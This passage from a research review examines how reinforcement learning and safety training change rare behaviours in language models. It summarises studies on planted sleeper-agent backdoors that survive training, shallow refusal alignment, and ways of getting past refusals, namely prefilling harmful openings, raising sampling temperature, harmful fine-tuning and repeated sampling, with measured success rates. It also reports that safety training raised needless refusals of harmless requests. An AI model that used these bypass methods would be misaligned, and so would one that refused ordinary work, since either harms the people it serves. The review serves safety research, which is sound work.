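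Training on mathematics also changed performance on kinds of tasks that the training set did not include. On a mix of instruction-following, logic and science tests, first-attempt accuracy roughly doubled, from 9.3% to between 17% and 19%, depending on the group size. The share solved within 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to between 55.7% and 67.3%, and successes that were rare before training thus became rarer.

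### Interference through shared parameters

The drop on other tasks has to come from shared parameters, because normalization acts on each prompt separately. A second experiment by Plyusov and colleagues isolates the effect of shared parameters. They trained a model to find its way through mazes and accepted only one path per maze as correct, so the model had no alternative correct answers to lose. The share of mazes solved at least once in many attempts still dropped early in training. By the end, models trained with ordinary GRPO solved 65.6% to 75.8% of mazes on the first attempt, depending on the group size, and only 67.3% to 76.9% within 256 attempts. For nearly every maze, a model now found the path either almost always or almost never.

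In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) use the term *negative interference* for this effect, in which learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. The dot product of two responses' gradients determines how an update on one affects the other, but calculating it routinely for a large model takes too much computation, so they measured its consequences instead. Before training, they sampled four answers to each training problem from the original model, then tracked the log-probability of those same answers during training.

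The correct answers in this set became steadily less likely. Over the same period, first-attempt accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell below the original model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the log-probability of correct answers tended to accompany larger drops in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. This correlation supports the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same loss of variety could cause both drops.

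Part of this result is mathematically guaranteed. The original model assigns its own samples a higher average log-probability than any different policy does, so the average over all the old answers must fall as training changes the policy. The fall among correct answers is more informative, because training could have shifted probability from the old mistakes to the old successes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model instead assigned lower probability to its old answers whether or not they were correct, including many that training presumably never sampled again.

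Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts in ten of the twelve combinations and raised it slightly in two. The largest drop, from 48% to 25%, was for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. The model's first-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 0.32% to 0.38%, so its few successes had become concentrated on fewer problems.

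In one case, the change was visible in how the model answered. Qwen2.5-Math models answer some questions by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate at first on the training problems, and it gradually replaced code during training. It also replaced code on Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, even though code had been more accurate there, and the model got worse on the questions it used to answer with code.

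The limit that PPO and GRPO set on changes in probability did little to stop this. Violations of the limit stayed stable among the responses in each training batch but grew steadily among the old answers outside the batch, because the limit applies only to sampled responses.

These results count heavily against the strong form of the claim, because the probabilities of unsampled responses change, sometimes substantially. Rare correct answers usually become less likely. Rare bad answers may well do the same, but neither set of experiments measured them. Even a drop in score from 70% to 64%, or from 48% to 25%, is far smaller than the reduction needed to turn a failure rate of one in a thousand into one in a billion. Interference also doesn't guarantee a decline, since the same shift toward ordinary language would have made any bad habit associated with ordinary language more common.

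### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Despite interference, reinforcement learning largely preserves a model's existing behavior by most overall measures. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared it with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example responses supplied by someone else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with each method under different settings. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

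Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Their scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but lowered those scores, most sharply in mathematics.

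The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% for the language models. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning with a smaller divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues traced to on-policy sampling. An on-policy algorithm that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from both good and bad examples generated by other models behaved much like supervised fine-tuning.

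They offer a theorem to explain why. If each response either succeeds or fails, then under certain conditions the policy gradient converges to the perfectly successful policy closest to the starting point in KL divergence. When nothing else restricts the policy, this closest policy removes every failure and scales up the probability of every success by the same factor. A model that started with a 50% success rate would double the probability of each correct response.

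Closeness in KL divergence preserves good and bad behavior alike because it depends only on probabilities. If one correct program in a million contains a security hole that the tests don't catch, the closest successful policy still puts that hole in one correct program in a million, just as it keeps harmless quirks of style. The theorem therefore comes close to the strong form of the claim for properties that don't affect the reward. It implies the reverse for failures that lower the reward, which all disappear at the limit, although a real run stops well before that point.

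The theorem does not fully agree with the tabular calculations. Shenfeld and colleagues model training as a series of projections, each of which moves the policy to the nearest suitable distribution. In the tabular model, a common response becomes more likely relative to a rarer one with equal reward, so the flawed programs would lose probability to the flawless ones simply because they started out rarer. Both models are idealizations, and a real network could behave like either or neither.

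A model can also stay very close to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, while a rare failure becomes a thousand times rarer or a thousand times more common. If a behavior falls from one in a million to one in a billion and everything else scales in proportion, the divergence from the original model is about 0.000006 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the behavior instead rises to one in a thousand, the divergence is about 0.001. By comparison, cutting a common behavior from 50% to 25% produces a divergence of about 0.14.

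The difference between common and rare behaviors helps reconcile *RL's Razor* with the results on interference. Ordinary benchmark scores, which mostly reflect what a model does often, barely changed, but there was a noticeable change in the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, which depends on what the model does once in several hundred attempts. Stable benchmark scores after training are therefore good evidence that common abilities survived, but weak evidence about rare behaviors.

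A KL penalty protected rare correct answers in the mathematics experiments. With groups of eight, Plyusov and colleagues found that it raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 72.0%, with almost no change in first-attempt accuracy. They did not test whether it also protects rare bad answers. The penalty does not depend on whether an answer is good or bad, so a developer who adds one to preserve variety will probably preserve some unwanted variety too.

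Rounding explains another apparent sign that reinforcement learning changes little. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that it modifies only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced the pattern and traced it to bfloat16, a compact number format in which small changes are lost to rounding. When they trained in a more precise format, performance was identical, but the changes were no longer limited to a small fraction of parameters. The original pattern is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning leaves most behaviors unchanged.

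### Planted behaviors

All of this evidence concerns behaviors that models already had. Researchers can also plant a bad behavior deliberately, so that they know what to look for and which prompts bring it out. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), which used supervised fine-tuning to give models an unwanted behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. According to the summary in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), the behavior persisted through reinforcement learning when the training prompts did not include the trigger.

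This case involves a common behavior in a rare situation. It shows that a model can behave well throughout training and still keep a bad behavior that training never brought out. It doesn't show how often models acquire such behaviors without anyone planting them. A behavior that researchers trained into a model with a sharply defined trigger may also be more separate from the rest of the model than one that emerged by accident.

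Barzdukas and colleagues set up an experiment in which training makes the unsampled behavior worse. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and multiple-choice science questions that could each appear with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 examples to teach the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, and after this fine-tuning the model chose each name about half the time.

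The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 480 prompts, all labeled A, and rewarded correct answers. After training, the model answered as Alice essentially every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A, close to the original Gemma model's 65%, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. When the researchers trained on prompts labeled B instead, the results were reversed.

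The model states a name before it answers. Rewards on A prompts make "I am Alice" more likely, and the model carries that choice over to B prompts, where Alice refuses. Refusals on B rose from about half of the responses to nearly all of them, even though the reinforcement learning stage included no B prompts. An untrained behavior can therefore get worse during training because it shares parameters with the trained one.

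The result held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. In another variation, the two characters did not give their names, and one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The effect was slightly weaker in one direction. After training on B, the model sometimes still reasoned in English on A and occasionally answered correctly. Spillover may depend on how tightly a single early choice controls the rest of the response.

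In a version of the experiment with dates, reinforcement learning made useful behaviors common even though they started out rare. The labels were years from 2024 to 2027, and the model learned three characters that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused all later ones. These characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions raised the 2025 character's share of responses to 81%, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 character's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

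In this version, the 2025 and 2026 characters both answer 2025 questions correctly, so the first round of training rewarded them equally. The 2025 character, which had three times as many examples, came to dominate, even though the 2026 character would have generalized better to the following year. None of the three characters ever answers a 2027 question, so training had no good behavior to select for that year. The zero follows from how the researchers built the model, so it shows that repeated updates on recent tasks can fail to help with future ones, but not how often they would.

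Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as existence proofs and stress that they are small and artificial. They varied the labels, the tasks and the method of identifying the characters one at a time, and found it hard to vary all three at once. The planted behaviors were also common from the start, at least on the prompts where they appeared. None of these experiments planted a behavior with a probability of one in a million and measured it again after training.

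Geodesic extends the same idea to motives in a small mathematical model. One motive leads to good behavior everywhere, a second leads to the same behavior in training but bad behavior elsewhere, and a third mostly fails at the task. Training removes the third, but the first two earn the same reward, so whichever was more common at the start ends up dominating. The experiments with Alice and Bob are the closest empirical counterpart that Geodesic cites, and Geodesic calls for less artificial experiments.

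One of its proposals would directly test whether unrewarded traits persist. Researchers would give a model a harmless trait that has no effect on reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins". They would vary how often the trait appears before reinforcement learning and measure how often it appears afterwards. A second version would tie the trait to a kind of task not used in training, so any change in the trait would have to come through shared parameters.

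## How far into a response does safety training reach?

In the experiments with Alice and Bob, the name at the start of a response determined whether the model went on to answer or refuse. Refusals in ordinary chat models also depend on how the response begins. A response that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, and one that begins with the requested instructions often continues with more of them. Safety training can therefore make harmful responses rare by changing little more than the model's probabilities over the first few tokens of a response. Safety training of this kind is called *shallow alignment*.

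Two models can look equally safe in an ordinary test and still differ greatly in depth. The probability of a harmful response is

P(harmful response) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation | harmful opening)

One model might begin a harmful response once in a million samples and always continue it. Another might begin one once in a thousand samples and continue it only once in a thousand of those cases. Both produce a harmful response about once in a million samples. But if something else supplies the harmful opening, the first model produces harm every time and the second only once in a thousand.

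### The first few tokens

The best-known measurements come from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024), which compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained chat versions. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

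To find where each chat model differed from its base model, the researchers fed both models the same harmful answer to each instruction, one token at a time. At each position they computed the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

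Two further tests changed the opening of the response. The Llama and Gemma base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so most of safety training's effect could come from teaching them to begin one. In the opposite test, the researchers started each response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The Llama chat model's rate of harmful output rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with 40.

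Even after 40 tokens of harmful text, the chat model avoided a harmful response in 43% of cases, although the base model might also have avoided one in some of those cases. Shallow alignment means that most of the change is at early positions, and these figures don't show that later positions stayed the same.

Further training on harmful examples quickly undid the refusals, and it too changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. Six updates raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a related experiment, Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept probabilities near their original values, mainly for the first five tokens. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Much of the refusal behavior evidently depended on those few tokens.

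Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each stage of training covers. People who write example responses for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to write one that starts out harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for what it writes after a harmful opening. This is the weak form of the claim, applied within a response. Chat models usually go through both stages, however, so the measurements don't show how much each one contributed.

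### Harm information

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Suppose that every finished response has a harm score between 0 and 1. Before the model writes anything, the expected harm h₀ is the average score over all the responses it might give. After each token, h_t is the average over the responses that are still possible. This running estimate moves up or down as the text grows and ends at the actual score. *Harm information* at position t is the average squared movement:

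I_t = average of (h_t − h_{t−1})²

Added up over all positions, harm information equals the variance of the harm score.

Imagine a model that begins to comply with a harmful request 10% of the time. Having complied at the first token, it recovers half the time at the second and otherwise gives the harmful answer. The estimate starts at 0.05. A refusal at the first token lowers it to 0, and compliance raises it to 0.5, so

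I₁ = 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225

At the second position, the estimate moves only in the 10% of responses that complied, from 0.5 to either 0 or 1:

I₂ = 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025

The second token therefore carries slightly more harm information than the first. If the chance of complying is reduced to one in a million and the rest of the model stays the same, harm information at the second position falls to 0.00000025. When the second token does decide between harm and safety, the odds are still even, but the model almost never reaches that point.

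Young connects this quantity to training by proving that position t contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

average over prefixes of Cov(h_t, ∇ ln P(token t | prefix))

A prefix is the text written so far, and Cov is the covariance across the possible next tokens. If every possible token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero, so later tokens contribute nothing once the prefix determines whether a response is harmful. Young calls the position where this happens the *harm horizon*. Individual updates may still change tokens beyond it, because GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, but those changes cancel out on average.

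The gradient contribution is also at most proportional to the square root of I_t, but this limit is loose for rare states. In the one-in-a-million example, the actual contribution at the second position is about a thousand times smaller than the limit, because the contribution shrinks in proportion to the chance of complying, while the limit shrinks only with the square root of that chance.

### Settled harm and unvisited states

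Harm information at a late position can be low because the outcome is already settled or because the model almost never gets there. Changing the numbers in the example separates these causes:

| Chance of complying at the first token | Chance of then continuing to harm | Harm information, first token | Harm information, second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.0225 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.088 | 0.00099 |
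| 1 in a million | 50% | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |

In the second row, whether the model complies almost entirely determines whether the response is harmful, so nearly all the information about harm is at the first token. In the third row, both positions have very little of this information because the model is almost always safe.

Training also has different results in the three cases. Let a be the chance of complying and b the chance of then continuing to harm, and give each position its own logits, as in the tabular model. Exact gradient training lowers the logit for continuing (1 − b)/(1 − a) times as fast as the logit for complying. Suppose training lowers the chance of complying from 10% to 0.01%. If the chance of continuing started at 50%, it falls to about 0.2% in the same run, and the model becomes safe at both positions. If it started at 99%, it falls only to 98.9%, so alignment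 is shallow.

If the chance of complying is one in a million at the start, perhaps because of earlier supervised fine-tuning, neither probability changes noticeably in a realistic number of training steps.

Young describes shallow alignment as the optimal solution to the standard training objective when the harm horizon is short. This is true of settled harm, but not of states that training never visits. The first row of the table uses the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.1 and a harmful response that scores one point lower than a safe one. The optimum reduces the chance of continuing harmfully after complying from 50% to about 0.005%. The chance of complying falls only from 10% to about 5%, because half of the complying responses were harmless. The chance of continuing harmfully falls just as far when compliance starts at one in a million. The problem, as with rare failures in general,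 is that training stops long before it reaches the optimum.

Young also proves that, under weak pressure against harm, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to that position's harm information. This divergence is an average over prefixes, weighted by how often the model produces them, so it can be tiny at a late position even if the model responds very differently after a rare harmful opening. Qi and colleagues inserted the harmful text themselves, so they measured the change after such an opening directly and found it was small.

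A developer's options also depend on which of the two causes applies. An unvisited state can still provide a strong training signal once the model is placed in it, and recovery training (covered in a later section) uses this signal. Settled harm is harder to correct. If a model recovers from a harmful opening only 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 responses that start from that opening contain a recovery to reward.

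### Continuing what has begun

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use the term *autoregressive consistency* for a language model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Once a refusal has started, the base model already gives a high probability to the rest of a typical refusal. When trained on a full refusal, the model therefore learns little after the first few tokens.

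The argument relies on the softmax factor p(1 − p), the rate at which a token's probability changes with its logit. At p = 0.99 this factor is only 0.0099, so a nearly certain token hardly responds to training. Lyu and colleagues use this to prove that gradients stay concentrated on the early tokens, provided that every later token is nearly certain and training doesn't move the model very far.

Their measurements support a weaker version of that condition. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and calculated the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. The average rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off at around 0.5. Since p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, where it equals 0.25, a token with that probability would be highly sensitive to training. But the average may come from a mix of nearly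 certain and uncertain tokens, in which case the mechanism would work only at some positions. Lyu and colleagues point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where the same thought can be worded in many ways, and they treat the result as evidence for a soft form of consistency.

Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, although a similar effect is plausible there. Besides harm information, Young's limit on the gradient has a second factor, the *Fisher information*. This measures how strongly the token probabilities at a position respond to changes in the model's parameters, and it tends to be small where the next token is nearly certain. A late token may therefore get a weak training signal because it makes little difference to harm, because the model already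 gives it a probability near 1, or for both reasons.

Consistency can also work against a refusal that is well under way. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, two older chat models went on to produce harmful text in more than 75% of cases. The opening of a response may therefore determine the outcome only when the model writes all the text itself.

### Do late changes matter for safety?

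A small change at late positions could still be a change toward safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, looked for signs of this by counting *base-favored tokens*, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. After non-refusing openings to harmful requests, they counted about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 from around the 15th position on, compared with 30 and 25 for ordinary requests. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words.

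The count of base-favored tokens is hard to interpret as a sign that safety training was left unfinished, as Bach and colleagues do. Probabilities sum to one, so any model that differs from its base must give some tokens a lower probability than the base does, and these include the ones that training successfully made less likely. The count also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

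Their intervention is more informative. While the safety-trained model was generating text, they penalized each token that the base model favored more, in proportion to the gap between the two models. After a four-token non-refusing opening, harmful output fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most standard tests stayed within one or two points. The penalty exaggerates existing differences between the models, which should not have made the model so much safer if the differences after the opening were unrelated to harm. But the intervention was strong, raising the KL divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, compared with about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones without it.

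Bach and colleagues attribute the weaker changes late in a response to training signals that fade over its length. They extend this argument to reinforcement learning, but it starts from the supervised objective, in which every token of an example is a target. A policy gradient instead depends on the advantage of a sampled response.

Young's theory concerns the policy gradient, but its simplest version gives each position separate parameters. A real network uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that changes the first token can also change the 50th. Young allows for this in an appendix and proves that changes beyond the harm horizon are uncorrelated with harm. This follows almost directly from the definition of the horizon, since later tokens can't affect a score that is already settled. Young also predicts that such changes will not make a model better at recovering from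 a harmful opening. The proof doesn't establish this, because a model could still learn to apologize after the harm score is settled.

### A test with an explicit decision

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing that prediction in *ShallowDefend*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision was right for the conversation and whether some reply followed, so the decision almost entirely determined the reward, whatever the reply contained.

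If each position had separate parameters, this reward would give the reply almost no average training signal. The researchers tested the reply by overwriting the decision in 104 held-out harmful conversations. When they forced a decision to comply, safety collapsed in models that had the same instructions but no reinforcement learning. The trained models remained much safer, and the Llama model trained on decisions alone was almost as safe as when it made its own decision. Shared parameters are the likely reason, so training one part of a response can make another part safer even when the reward does not depend on the second part.

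This protection weakened later in the reply. In another test, the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few tokens. The trained Llama model's safety declined gradually, but the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version.

Ma and colleagues also compared the models token by token. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over the positions where the assessment would normally be, peaked near where the decision usually comes, and then faded. They were not concentrated in the first few words, as they were in the models that Qi and colleagues studied. The match with the assessment is only approximate, because the scoring used the original model's direct reply, which contained no assessment or decision.

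Removing parts of the format gives clearer evidence of which parts mattered. Removing the decision line reduced safety on every test and left the model less safe than the original Llama model against human-written attacks. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. Ma and colleagues had therefore moved the decisive point from the opening words to an explicit decision, and on Llama they had also strengthened what came after it.

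With the decision-only reward, the average share of safe replies across five tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. The models also refused more harmless requests. On one test, these refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

### Reinforcement learning without safety training

Chat models go through several stages of training, but experiments on mathematics can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured how much the next-token probabilities differed at each position in solutions written by the trained versions. The probabilities were nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with no KL penalty and looser limits on each update,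 and at more than 98% for the version trained under stricter limits.

The average change was largest near the beginning, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end. Individual solutions varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions, but its average effect was also largest near the start. Safety training is therefore not the only kind of training whose changes are concentrated at the beginning, and reinforcement learning can also make large changes much further into a response when a choice there affects the reward.

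The few changed positions strongly affected accuracy. The team progressively recovered the accuracy gain by replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices, and removed it by replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's. These mathematics solutions are text that the trained model actually writes, whereas Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that a chat model almost never writes. The mathematics results therefore show how far training reaches in text the model normally writes, but provide little evidence about what happens after an unfamiliar opening.

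### Reasoning models

Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to reconsider a harmful request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models with between about 7 and 20 billion parameters and found that they seldom do so. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first token's text predicted this far less well, so most of the information was in the internal state.

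The researchers then cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled several answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, answers from the same starting text nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning passages contained an apparent change of mind, and 71% to 92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Most of the rest moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

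Existing safety methods did not reliably make it more common. Ri and colleagues tested training on example reasoning and training on preferences between responses, and both mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. One method reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. The two methods they describe as based on reinforcement learning were trained on preferences, so we can conclude little from these results about on-policy training with a safety reward.

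In some reasoning models, the end of the reasoning appears to determine whether the model refuses. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to detect an internal signal associated with refusal. In models with poor safety records, the signal stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop. Suppressing about 3% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, brought the rate of successful attacks below 10%, which is evidence that something near the end of the reasoning helped cause the failures.

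The two findings may be compatible. Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary requests that it answered, so the classifier may have learned to detect harmful requests regardless of whether the model would refuse. Ri and colleagues trained theirs to predict the actual outcome, on both harmful and harmless requests. A model could recognize a request as harmful throughout its reasoning and still be likely to comply from the start.

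*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that more reasoning did not make safety more robust. Under one kind of disturbance, the drop in performance grew from 6.67 percentage points without reasoning to 9.16 with 2,048 reasoning tokens and 12.51 with 4,096. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that recent open models, including reasoning models, remain vulnerable to attacks that prefill the start of a response with non-refusing text.

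All these tests measure fairly common behavior. Ri and colleagues treated an outcome as fixed when at least 95 of 100 sampled answers agreed. By that standard, a model's refusal counts as fixed whether the model complies with a harmful request once in 50 attempts or once in a million.

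## What do higher temperature, repeated sampling and best-of-n selection bring back?

A rare response can become common without any change to the model's weights or the prompt. A user can raise the *temperature*, a sampling setting that flattens the model's probabilities and so changes how likely a response is on a single draw. A user can also use *repeated sampling*, drawing many responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change that probability but gives a rare response more chances to appear. In *best-of-n selection*, a developer draws n responses and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest, so the effect depends on the scoring model.

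### Temperature

The sampling software divides every logit by the temperature T before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At T = 1, the model's own probabilities apply. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, which is *greedy decoding*. For any two tokens, the odds (the ratio of their probabilities) change as follows:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

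If a harmful opening token has only one rival, a dominant refusal token, its probability becomes:

| Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 1.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 19% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Raising the temperature increases the rarest token's probability by the largest factor. If a developer trains at T = 1 and a user runs the model at T = 2, a one-in-a-million opening appears a thousand times as often as it did in training. Higher temperature moves all odds toward even, so it also makes very common failures less common. If a single token determined whether a model complied with a request, a model that complies 90% of the time at T = 1 would comply only 75% of the time at T = 2.

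Depth of alignment makes little difference to how often a higher temperature brings back harmful outputs. Of the two models compared earlier, one always continues a harmful opening and the other rarely does, but each produces harm about once in a million samples. At T = 2, both rates rise to about one in a thousand.

A higher temperature also raises the probability of thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary. Suppose the refusal token has a probability of 99.9%, the harmful opening has 0.05%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.05%. At T = 2, the nonsensical tokens together have a probability of 69%, the refusal token has 31%, and the harmful opening has only 0.7%. Nonsensical tokens become more likely at every later position too, so the text soon becomes incoherent. Sampling software often discards the least likely tokens to prevent this, but it may then discard the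 harmful opening as well.

Research on decoding settings as a safety problem goes back at least to 2023, when Huang, Gupta and colleagues published *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), they found that changing settings such as temperature was enough to make safety-trained open models produce harmful responses much more often.

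Howard and colleagues ran their own test on seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at higher temperatures, with settings that discard unlikely tokens. At T = 2, 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts. If the other 8.1% of responses were all non-refusals and every prompt were equally likely to produce them, about 57% of prompts would have produced at least one. The non-refusals therefore seem to cluster on certain prompts, although the 8.1% also includes incoherent text.

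About half of the test prompts were harmless, and the models refused some of them needlessly, so a lost refusal is not always harmful. Among prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the responses at T = 2 were harmful.

On prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused, 43% of its responses at T = 2 departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, yet about 93% of its responses on that benchmark were still refusals. Most of the responses that lost the usual opening must therefore have been refusals with different openings, which complicates the view that refusals depend on a few opening words.

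At more ordinary temperatures, raising the temperature makes answers vary more but does not clearly increase harm. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. But the rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers had become too incoherent to count as compliance. Much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that the model should refuse.

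Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They drew 1,000 responses per request from Llama 3.1 8B without altering the requests, and the share of requests with at least one harmful response peaked near a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures produced more repetitive refusals, and higher ones soon produced nonsense.

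### Asking the same question again

If each response shows a behavior with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a behavior has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one response, the chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5% in 100 independent responses, 63% in 1,000 and 99.995% in 10,000. The risk per response stays at 0.1% throughout.

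Angell and colleagues measured this on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks, meaning no wording designed to get around a refusal. They drew one greedy response to each request from five safety-trained models, then 10,000 responses at T = 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
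| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding chooses the same tokens every time, so repeating it cannot reveal rare behavior. The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. Beyer and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two models under an automated attack when they increased the number of samples from one to 50.

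Drawing so many responses also gives the judge, which for Angell and colleagues was a language model trained to score harmfulness, many chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests at least once if each were sampled 10,000 times. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because even if every harmful response attributed to that model were a mistake, false alarms would affect only 17.9% of requests, compared with the 74.0% reported for Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison assumes that the judge errs about equally often on both models' text, which nobody has shown.

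A smaller experiment shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the scoring method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each at T = 0.8. In their main test, which used one response per request, all three of their scoring methods gave a success rate of zero. With 100 responses, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% when any response without a refusal phrase counted, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Some apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The researchers' informal reading gave about 42%, so the increase from zero is probably real, but checking only for refusal phrases more than doubled it.

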